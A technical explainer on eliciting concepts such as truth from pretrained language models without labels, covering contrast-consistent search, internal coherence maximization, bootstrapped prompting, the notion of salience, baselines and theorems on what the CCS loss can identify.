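# Salience and the limits of eliciting concepts from pretrained models without labels

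## What it means to draw a concept out of a model without labels

Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a language model to apply a concept it has already learned, such as truth or mathematical correctness, without showing it any correct answers. It responds to a weakness in the usual way of steering models, in which people label a model's answers as right or wrong, or label which of two they prefer, and a developer trains the model on those labels. This works as long as the people can judge the answers correctly. When the model is better at the task than they are, their labels contain errors, and the model learns those errors in training.

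*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably label whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Human labels are already unreliable on some smaller tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written and were right about 60% of the time. A language model trained on correct labels reached about 80%, which labels from the five people could not get out of the model.

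### Models, prompts and probes

A pretrained model, also called a base model, has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, over a very large body of text, and not yet to follow instructions or please a user. It has still learned a good deal about concepts such as correctness, because, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, an internal representation of truth is useful for many prediction tasks. Its default output need not reflect this knowledge, because a base model continues the text it is given. When that text resembles a careless student's work, the most likely continuation is a careless answer.

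There are several ways to get at what the model has learned. The cheapest is a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question; a few-shot prompt puts some worked examples in front of it. Either way the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay as they are. Fine-tuning does change the weights, by continuing the training on examples of the task. A probe leaves the output aside altogether. While a model processes a text $x$, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations $\phi(x)$, and a probe is a small classifier on top of them, usually a linear one:

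$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so the probe's output is something like a probability that the text is true.

People ordinarily use correct labels to choose worked examples, fine-tune a model or fit a probe. Label-free methods instead use some general property of correct answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from the 2022 paper, fits a probe that gives confident and opposite verdicts on two versions of a question, one answered yes and the other answered no. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Both methods still need people. In the forum post that announced ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*,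 ICM's developers write that someone still has to supply a description of the task or a written set of principles.

Elicitation differs from teaching because it presupposes that the concept is already in the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes elicitation as surfacing structure that is present but hard to reach, and teaching as adding structure that the model lacked. The two are hard to tell apart from a model's performance, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same zero-shot score, and both can improve with more labels.

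Their proposal is to count how much usable information the labels put into the model. Go through $n$ labelled examples in order and record, before each update, the loss $\ell$ on the next label, meaning how badly the model predicted it. Then subtract the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})\right]$$

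In this formula, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^{*}$ is its weights at the end. With random labels, the total is near zero because nothing the model learns from them helps on new examples.

One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models explains why elicitation can take so few examples. Suppose a model could apply any of 1,024 equally likely rules to a task, and a single example fits only one of them. That example removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if its label is just yes or no. Similarly, "What is 2 + 2?" can be answered correctly with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which kind of answer the user wants without teaching the model any arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that real training mixes effects that such toy models separate, but the example helps explain the condition that limits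 every label-free method.

### The salience condition and three situations it covers

Wen and colleagues note as a limitation that ICM "cannot elicit any concepts or skills unless they are 'salient' to the pretrained model." Their example is a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, which the method had no way of finding. The claim is easy to accept but rather hard to make precise, because people use it for three situations that call for different remedies: the concept may be absent, outranked or unspecified.

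Elicitation can't draw out a concept that the model lacks. Someone who speaks no Hungarian, asked to sort Hungarian sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, may well produce two piles, perhaps long sentences and short ones, but no amount of coaxing will produce the right piles. A small base model faced with research-level proofs is in the same position. The remedy is to teach it the concept or use a better model.

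An outranked concept is still represented in the model, but another concept is more conspicuous. Suppose a man asks his friend to divide a box of family photographs into two piles and says no more. The friend separates black-and-white from colour, but the man wanted indoors and outdoors, which the friend could have told apart just as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) produced a similar result in language models in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. When they added a character's opinion to film reviews, the label-free methods sorted by that opinion, although the activations still encoded whether the review itself was positive.

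When a concept is unspecified, the problem is that the request doesn't identify it. Suppose a host asks a guest to fetch "the good plates" from a cupboard that holds blue plates and white ones. The guest can see the colours, but nothing in the cupboard or the request indicates that the host means the blue plates. The sun poems are an example of this problem, although Wen and colleagues present them as a failure of salience. They asked the model only which poem was better, and they note that it had no access to their personal preference. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely detect the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the word should decide which poem was better.

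The word "recover" fits only the outranked concept. An absent concept can't be recovered because the model doesn't have it. When a concept is unspecified, the missing information is about the person who set the task, and that person has to supply it. "Disambiguate" is a better verb for this case, and Donoway and colleagues use it to describe how a few examples clarify which of its existing abilities the model should apply.

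The line between an outranked concept and an unspecified one is blurry. A label-free method has only the data and the prompt to work with, so some other concept will always outrank a target that nobody names. A practical test is to name the concept in the prompt and see whether the labels change. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked models about the factual correctness of political statements, and nearly every method still returned labels that fitted the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Factual correctness was therefore outranked, though it would have been better described as unspecified if the wording of the prompt had fixed the problem.

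A model may have a concept but not apply it to the text it is processing, much as a good speller can read a page for its plot and miss the typos. In their 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires a model to be capable of evaluating whether an input is true and to actually do so while processing that input. They add that it is unclear when these conditions hold. Any probe would miss a concept that the model has but isn't using, though a different prompt might lead the model to use it.

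### Stand-ins for a missing definition

Salience has no agreed definition, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions. One workable definition is how strongly a model, given certain data and a certain prompt, tends to sort the data by one concept instead of another. Researchers measure related quantities rather than measuring this tendency directly.

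The easiest proxy for a concept's salience is how well a prompt can elicit it. If zero-shot or few-shot prompting performs nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, the concept must already have been fairly salient. Burns and colleagues make this comparison in the weak-to-strong paper, but caution that prompting probably looks better than it should on tasks that resemble something in the pretraining text.

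Another measure of salience is the concept's share of the variation in the activations. One subtracts the activations for one half of each contrast pair (the same question answered "Yes" and answered "No") from those for the other half, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most across pairs, the first principal component. The 2022 paper found that this direction often separated true from false, and on that basis called truth a salient feature. This measure comes closest to the comparative reading, since it ranks whatever the activations contain. The result also depends on how the activations are prepared, because before normalization the largest difference between the two halves is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".

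*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests measuring a concept's saliency by how accurately a linear probe can read it, where the probe is a linear classifier fitted to the model's frozen activations with correct labels. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, a probe can score well by memorizing individual words. Researchers therefore run control tasks, in which they give word types random labels, to see how much of a probe's score memorization could explain. A readable concept also may not affect the model's predictions. Testing this requires an intervention, such as deleting the direction the probe found and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Two concepts can both be perfectly readable, so readability is better evidence that a concept is present than that it is the most salient. Roughly, a concept that is present but less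 salient than another should be highly readable and account for a small share of the variation.

Then there is the number of labels needed. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, treat the job as one of cost, asking how few labels will bring out what a model can already do, and report weak evidence that larger models need fewer. They also put two worked examples in front of each question during fine-tuning, with the stated aim of making the task more salient. Whether the answers in those worked examples were reliable hardly mattered, while the quality of the labels used for the fine-tuning itself mattered a lot. A plausible explanation is that the examples showed the model what the task was and left the question of right answers to the training. A low label count is therefore ambiguous. It may reflect a concept near the surface, or a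 request that one example was enough to clarify. (The 2022 paper counts something else again, the unlabelled pairs that CCS needs, and found that it sometimes did well with a single one.)

Researchers keep proposing new proxies for salience. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) bases its proxy on the facts a model mentions without being prompted for them. The model writes 90 tokens (word pieces) after each of two openings, one of which is the subject's name followed by "is best known for". A fact counts as prominent if a distinctive word from the right answer appears in either continuation. This measures how readily a subject evokes a fact, which differs from how a model sorts a dataset, though both are called salience.

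### Floor and ceiling

A label-free method's accuracy means little until there is something below it and something above it to compare.

Probes with random weights are a better baseline for label-free probes than guessing, which gives 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 forum post, Fabien Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. They score this high partly because of how probes are scored. The CCS objective cannot determine which side of the probe means "true", so researchers score both readings and keep the better one, and a probe that is right 30% of the time is recorded as 70% accurate. Random probes also do well because many different directions in the activations carry some information about the answer. One of the developers of CCS fairly replied under the post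 that a rise from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors fivefold, but a label-free probe that scored 76% on such a dataset would barely improve on random probes.

Prompting methods need their own baselines. Canavan and colleagues use a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with random labels, which shows the model the format of the task without giving any information about the right answers. Wen and colleagues found that zero-shot prompting of base models was often no better than guessing on their three main benchmarks, even with a carefully optimized prompt.

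The labelled ceiling is the performance the same model achieves with golden labels, the benchmark's own correct answers. For a label-free probe, the ceiling comes from a probe fitted to the same activations with those labels. For a prompting method, it comes from a few-shot prompt with correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the fine-tuned version as "everything the strong model knows", which is too generous because training on enough labels can teach the model new things as well as elicit what it already knows.

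To interpret a label-free method's failure, we need to know the labelled ceiling. Suppose the method scores 55% on two tasks. If the ceiling on the first is 57%, the task can barely be done from the model's activations even with labels, so we learn nothing about salience from the failure. If the ceiling on the second is 95%, the activations contain what the task requires, and the method has found something else. Roger checks this first, keeping only datasets on which a labelled probe reaches at least 90%. With GPT-J, a model trained only on text prediction, he found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS on the last layer much worse, while the labelled probe on the same layer did as well as before. Without the labelled probe, it would have been natural to conclude that the extra words had removed the information.

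A high ceiling makes it unlikely that the concept is absent, but it doesn't show whether the concept was outranked or unspecified. Scoring the predictions against a rival concept as well helps settle this. Farquhar and colleagues do this with the film reviews, comparing the same predictions with the review's real sentiment and with the character's opinion. If the predictions match the sentiment only at chance but match the character's opinion almost perfectly, that opinion is the competing concept.

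All of these checks, including the floors, need correct answers, because scoring even a random probe requires comparing its outputs with them. Researchers can therefore run the checks only where people already have the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that on the tasks label-free methods are meant for, a method that has picked the wrong concept may give no sign of it until it fails badly.

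## How the label-free methods work

CCS optimizes for opposite verdicts on a contrast pair, and ICM optimizes for labels that predict one another. Neither property is defined in terms of truth, and the same goes for what two simpler related methods, principal component analysis and bootstrapped prompting, look for. If these methods find truth rather than some other concept, the preference for truth must come from the model, and one can trace the steps at which it enters.

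### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from contrast pairs. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the text that ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ is the one that ends in "No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. One of the two texts is true, and nobody has to know which. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the final token, usually from a single layer. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on an unmodified set of maths problems, and choosing a layer this way requires correct labels.

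The model's bias toward some features affects the probe through these activations. The probe can only find features of the text that the model represents under that particular prompt, and some of these account for far more of the variation in the activations than others.

At this point the largest difference within a pair is still the last word, "Yes" or "No". CCS tries to remove it by subtracting each group's average:

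$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ that of all the "No" texts.

A simplified picture shows what survives. Suppose question $i$ contributes $c_i$ to both activations, the last word adds $a$ for "Yes" and $-a$ for "No", and truth adds $t$ to the true text and $-t$ to the false one. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the right answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no, with average $\bar{s}$. Then

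$$\phi(x_i^+) = c_i + a + s_i t, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = c_i - a - s_i t$$

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2(s_i - \bar{s})\,t$$

The subtraction removes the effect of the last word, as intended, but truth remains only to the extent that the right answers vary. If half of them are yes, $\bar{s}$ is zero and the subtraction doesn't reduce the variance along $t$. If 90% are yes, $\bar{s}$ is 0.8, and that variance falls to $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of what it was. A rival feature that still splits the data evenly keeps all of its variance, so it may then have more variance than truth. If every answer is yes, the subtraction removes truth as well as the effect of the word "Yes".

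The subtraction therefore works best on balanced data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all the original CCS experiments used training sets with balanced correct labels, which someone without labels couldn't guarantee.

Next, a linear probe reads the normalized activations $\tilde\phi$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ and offset $b$ to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

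$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, which is why there is a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence loss has a trivial solution of its own, since a probe that gives zero to every text minimizes it perfectly. Some sample values show how the two work together:

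| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. To answer a question, they average the probe's two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\right)$, and compare the result with 0.5.

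The top and bottom rows of the table have the same total, although they give opposite answers. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every $p$ into $1 - p$, and for a pair whose probabilities add up to one, neither loss changes. This is why CCS can't determine which of its two groups is the true one. (When the probabilities don't quite add up, the original confidence loss slightly favours low values. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats zero and one alike, which makes the symmetry exact.)

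Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the false statements. Joining two statements from different groups with "and" produces a false statement, because one of the two is false. The group the probe puts this combined statement in must therefore be the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such combinations and the probe has separated the statements by truth.

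### The pull towards large directions

Many features could satisfy the consistency loss because they take opposite values on the two halves of a pair. One example is whether a character in the prompt agrees with the answer given, "Yes" or "No". The confidence loss helps to choose among these features by favoring those whose values differ more between the two halves.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) show in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* why the confidence loss favors high-variance directions. The probe's output approaches zero or one only when $|\theta^T\tilde\phi(x)|$ is large. If the length of $\theta$ is fixed, training can make this value large by pointing $\theta$ in the direction where the activations vary most. In their experiments on film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of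 the activations. (A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0.) Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the high-variance directions.

The confidence loss does more than keep the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which is the usual reason given for it. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by other means, fixing the length of $\theta$ and discarding directions in which the training data don't vary at all. When they then dropped the confidence loss, accuracy on five datasets fell from between 87% and 100% to between 58% and 74%. They attribute the drop to directions in which the data vary little, where consistency is easy to achieve because both probabilities stay near 0.5 and add up to about one, whatever the text.

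One proposal is to require relative consistency, meaning that what the two halves of a pair have in common should be small along $\theta$ compared with the total variation along $\theta$. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra that needs no random starting point. It also reduces the bias towards directions with large variation, which CCS has even when the feature of interest varies little.

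### Principal components of the differences

Burns and colleagues also classified pairs without training a probe, using the first principal component of the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. This method splits the pairs at zero along this component. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two sides are interchangeable, as in CCS.

The resemblance to CCS goes deeper than it looks. Let $u$ and $v$ be the values of $\theta^T\tilde\phi$ for the "Yes" and the "No" text. Both average zero after the subtraction, so

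$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv]$$

The squared terms are large when $u$ and $v$ are far from zero, which is a form of confidence, and the last term raises the variance when they have opposite signs, a form of consistency. Maximizing this variance therefore favors roughly the same properties as minimizing the two CCS losses.

The model's preference is easy to see here, because the method simply returns whatever varies most within the pairs.

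Variance is a somewhat arbitrary measure of strength, though. Burns and colleagues point out that one could stretch a direction in one layer and shrink it again in the next without changing the network's behaviour. They therefore tried another variant, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimizes the variance within the clusters divided by the total variance, a ratio that doesn't change when a direction is stretched.

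### Internal coherence maximization

ICM searches over the labels themselves. Each example is a claim, for instance a proposed solution to a maths problem, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "I think this claim is" with "True" or "False". Wen and colleagues score a whole set of labelled examples $D$ with

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

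$\mathcal{P}$ is the mutual predictability. The method computes it by hiding each label in turn, putting all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and recording the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden label. $\mathcal{I}$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{I}$.

People write the simple rules that define a contradiction. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other. Apart from these rules and the wording of the task, the score depends only on the model's own probabilities.

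The rules are there to stop the search from giving every example the same label, which would score well on mutual predictability. After a long run of examples labeled "True", another "True" is easy to predict, regardless of the examples' content. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search nearly always ended with identical labels on one dataset of paired chatbot responses.

Their appendix has an example with four statements. Statement $x_1$ is "lying is more harmless than honesty", and $x_2$ reverses the comparison. Statement $x_3$ is "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and $x_4$ reverses it. (Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting them to pass without fixing the code.) Each pair must get one True and one False. The paper gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented. Each row uses a single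 value for all four labels to keep the sums short. The sums use natural logarithms and $\alpha = 50$, Wen and colleagues' starting value. The formula for $\mathcal{I}$ runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each contradiction twice.

| Labels for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Probability of each label given the others | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
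| Reversed: True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Mixed: False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The intended labelling scores better than its reversal, although both are free of contradictions and follow a single rule. The difference comes entirely from the gap between 0.90 and 0.60, which reflects the model's existing concept of "harmless". A model without that concept would give both labellings the same probabilities, and the score couldn't separate them. The mixed labelling, which marks lying as harmful but hacking the tests as harmless, scores worst because no single concept fits it.

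The all-True labelling scores highest of the four, even though it contains contradictions. With $\alpha$ at 50, a penalty of 4 is small next to the gain in predictability. The intended labelling would score highest only if $\alpha$ were below about 18, and Wen and colleagues used 50, or sometimes 20 or 30. The numbers in this example are made up, and a real model is unlikely to be 95% sure of a fourth "True" after seeing only three. But Wen and colleagues do report that maximizing $U$ alone left many contradictions in the labels, and this weighting is a plausible reason. ICM therefore repairs each contradictory pair directly, by choosing the consistent option with the highest score. In the example, this rules out the all-True labelling, and the intended one scores highest of those that remain.

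### The search for labels

Trying every possible labelling is out of the question for a thousand examples, so ICM builds one up step by step.

The search begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. With no examples, the model has too little context to identify the task and does little better than chance. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with every example labelled, either randomly or with the model's zero-shot predictions, but the search often got stuck in a bad labelling.

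At each step, ICM then draws a new example or redraws one it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes. New examples that share a rule with labelled ones get priority. The model labels the drawn example with all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and ICM takes the more probable label. It repairs any contradictions this causes before evaluating the result, so a correct new label can displace an older wrong one.

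Finally ICM compares the score before and after. If the change $\Delta$ is positive, it accepts the new labels. If not, it accepts them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\log n}\right)$$

The idea comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts worse solutions early on to avoid settling on the first decent one.

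A new example adds its own log-probability, which is never positive, to the sum, so a new label usually lowers $U$ unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. If the other labels' probabilities don't change, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers $U$ by about 5.3 points, and ICM accepts it 59% of the time at the first step and 5% of the time at the hundredth. A label with a probability of 0.6 lowers $U$ by about 25.5 points, and ICM accepts it 8% of the time at the first step and less than one time in a million at the hundredth.

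So ICM probably starts with the examples that are easy for the model, and labels the hard ones once the prompt contains enough to make them predictable. In the 2026 forum post *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suggested this as one of five possible reasons for ICM's performance. Which examples are easy depends on the concept that the early labels happened to suggest, so the model's preferences matter here too. If the first few dozen labels fit some other concept better than the intended one, ICM will more readily accept later labels that also fit that other concept. Returning to old examples offers some protection against this, but the model relabels them with the other labels still in the prompt.

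### Fine-tuning in place of long prompts

The search needs every labelled example to fit in one prompt. School maths examples are short enough for this, but a single example in the data for training a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on the labelled examples instead of including them in the prompt.

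Measuring mutual predictability exactly in this way would take a separate fine-tuned model for every example, each trained on all the rest. The second version approximates this with folds, which are equal random portions of the data:

1. The model labels the whole dataset zero-shot. Within each group of examples that a rule connects, the most confident prediction stands, and the others change to agree with it.
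2. ICM divides the data into folds and keeps connected examples together.
3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the current labels of all the other folds, and this copy relabels the fold.
4. It repairs contradictions as in step 1, merges the folds, trains the model on the new labels, and goes back to step 2.

With ten folds, each round on 5,000 examples requires ten copies of the model instead of 5,000. Connected examples stay in the same fold because a copy trained on "A is better than B" could otherwise work out the label for "B is better than A" without judging either response.

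This procedure is less like the original than the shared name suggests. It uses no random starting labels or temperature, and it never computes $U$ or rejects a label. It also starts from zero-shot predictions for the whole dataset, and the smaller version often got stuck when it started that way. Retraining and relabelling in bulk may make it easier to get unstuck, but the model's zero-shot predictions have more influence than in the original because they determine every label in the first round.

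### Bootstrapped prompting

Bootstrapped prompting, like ICM, uses the model's own labels to help it label more examples, but it drops ICM's score and search. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, the model first labels a random part of the data zero-shot. They then put eight of these examples, with their predicted labels, into the prompt for each example in a new part of the data. The predictions from that round go into longer prompts of 32 or 128 examples. Two rounds were enough.

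Each prediction compares the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, and their difference serves as a truth score. Two variants of the method use this score. The confident variant passes on only the 64 "True" and 64 "False" predictions with the most extreme scores out of 512. The consistent variant applies rules like ICM's between rounds. Among several solutions to one maths problem, the highest-scoring solution gets "True" if its score is above zero, along with any others that reach the same numerical answer, and the rest get "False".

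Every prompt contains equal numbers of examples labelled "True" and "False". This makes it harder for the labels to drift towards a single value, which ICM relies on its rules to prevent. However, the real split between true and false may be far from even.

The model's biases matter most in the zero-shot round, because all later prompts derive from its labels. If most of those labels follow the intended concept, the errors are scattered and the next prompt still conveys the concept fairly well. But if most follow a different concept, the next prompt conveys that one instead, and further rounds will probably make the labels match it more consistently.

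### A shared objective

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, relate both prompting methods to a quantity they call coherence. It is the log-probability of a whole set of labels, which one gets by going through the examples in order and conditioning each label on the earlier ones only:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P\left(y_n \mid x_n,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})\right)$$

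In their example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance that they choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries. Mustard and ketchup are each more likely than mayonnaise when each question is considered separately, at 35% against 30%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers. Coherence favours answers that are probable as a set, and the model's pretraining determines which sets are probable.

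In one form of bootstrapping, the model labels one example at a time, with all the earlier examples and their labels in the prompt. This approximates sampling labels according to their coherence. ICM's mutual predictability instead conditions each label on all the others, including later ones.

The difference matters for reversed labels. Coherence includes the model's prediction of the first label with no other examples in context, so a reversed labelling scores lower for contradicting that prediction. Mutual predictability has no such term. If two hundred reversed examples are enough for the model to infer that "True" now means "more harmful", each reversed label becomes easy to predict from the rest, and the reversal can score almost as well as the intended labelling. In that case, ICM avoids the reversal mostly because its search starts from a handful of mixed labels and uses the model's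 own interpretation to choose most of the early ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS on several datasets. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising, because for a probe, predicting each label from the others amounts to looking for a wide gap between two groups of activations, and CCS's confidence loss also rewards such a gap.

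## Theory: what a label-free objective can and cannot pick out

The CCS loss gives truth no advantage over any other yes/no feature of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in two theorems with proofs short enough to check by hand.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. It could give the right answer, or the result of a coin flip. Now define a probe by

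$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, zero, and that it classifies every question according to $h$.

The table illustrates why with four questions. It compares a probe for truth with a probe for an irrelevant feature, whether the question begins with "Is".

| Question | Right answer | Truth probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | "Is" probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ |
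|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the question about cats, the truth probe has a consistency loss of $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0$ and a confidence loss of $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$. The "Is" probe has $[0 - (1 - 1)]^2 = 0$ and $\min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0$. The other rows repeat these two combinations, so both probes have a total loss of zero. The averaged estimate $\tfrac{1}{2}(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-))$ is 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for the pair (0, 1), so the truth probe returns the right answers and the "Is" probe returns "yes" for exactly the questions that begin with "Is". The calculation doesn't depend on what $h$ means, so each of the 16 ways of labelling the four questions gives a probe with zero loss.

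The second theorem covers real probes, whose outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1 because they pass through a sigmoid function. Given any probe and any classifier $g$, we can construct a new probe by replacing both of the original probe's outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever its prediction differs from $g$. The new probe agrees with $g$ on every question and has the same loss as the original.

Suppose the original probe outputs 0.8 and 0.3 for a pair. Its averaged estimate is 0.75, so it predicts yes. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.7, the estimate is 0.25, and the prediction is no. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence loss is 0.04 in both cases if we use the symmetric version from Farquhar and colleagues, which measures the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. The original confidence loss would be 0.09 before the replacement and 0.04 after it, which is why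 the theorem needs the correction. A dataset of 1,000 questions has $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, and for each one there is a probe with the same loss as the trained probe.

In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that if CCS works, the logic of its loss can't be the reason. Its success "becomes an empirical claim about inductive biases", which are whatever leads a learning procedure to one solution when many fit equally well. For CCS, these include the choice of model, prompt and training algorithm.

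### What a linear probe can express

The theorems allow the probe to be any function, whereas CCS uses a linear one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and that even if it can, training may not find it. They also think the burden of proof is on defenders of CCS, since nobody has given a theoretical reason why linear probes should find knowledge and little else.

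A probe that only detected the word "Is", an irrelevant feature, would give the same output for both halves of a pair, so its consistency loss would be 1, the worst possible. To get a low loss, the probe has to output 1 when the question begins with "Is" and the answer is "Yes", or when neither is the case, and 0 otherwise. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) with the outputs swapped. A linear function can't compute it from the two features alone, because if the four combinations are the corners of a square, no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. A linear probe could therefore express it only if the model represented the combination along a separate direction.

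It may well do so. One commenter under the forum post points out that with separate directions for $a$, $b$ and $a \oplus b$ (the XOR), a linear readout can compute any yes/no function of $a$ and $b$. For instance, "both $a$ and $b$" is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - (a \oplus b))$. Such a representation would be useful to later layers, and the commenter reports that plots of the activations fit this account. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise describes how a feature that is identical in both halves of a pair can still mislead a probe by inducing another feature that differs between them.

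Linearity is also a weak restriction on a small dataset. A dataset of $n$ questions gives $2n$ activation vectors, so if a layer has 8,000 activations and there are fewer than 4,000 questions, the vectors will usually be linearly independent before CCS subtracts the averages. A linear probe can then match any labelling of those questions that contains at least one yes and one no, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. But matching a random labelling would probably take very large weights, and the probe would be useless on new questions. Linearity therefore does more to exclude random labellings than to exclude regular but irrelevant features like "begins with 'Is'", which would carry over to new questions.

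### Checking the candidates

One defence of CCS is that, although several features satisfy its loss, they are few enough for a researcher to list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. The eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem would help with the listing because it returns competing features together, as a set of perpendicular directions, each scored by how consistently it separates the two halves of the pairs.

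Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own knowledge. Stricter conditions wouldn't necessarily help. Requiring that "A and B" be true only when A and B are both true would exclude the "Is" probe, but it wouldn't exclude a probe that tracks the beliefs of a consistent believer in astrology.

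I find no reason in the theorems themselves to expect many such believers, however, and the evidence for them is thin.

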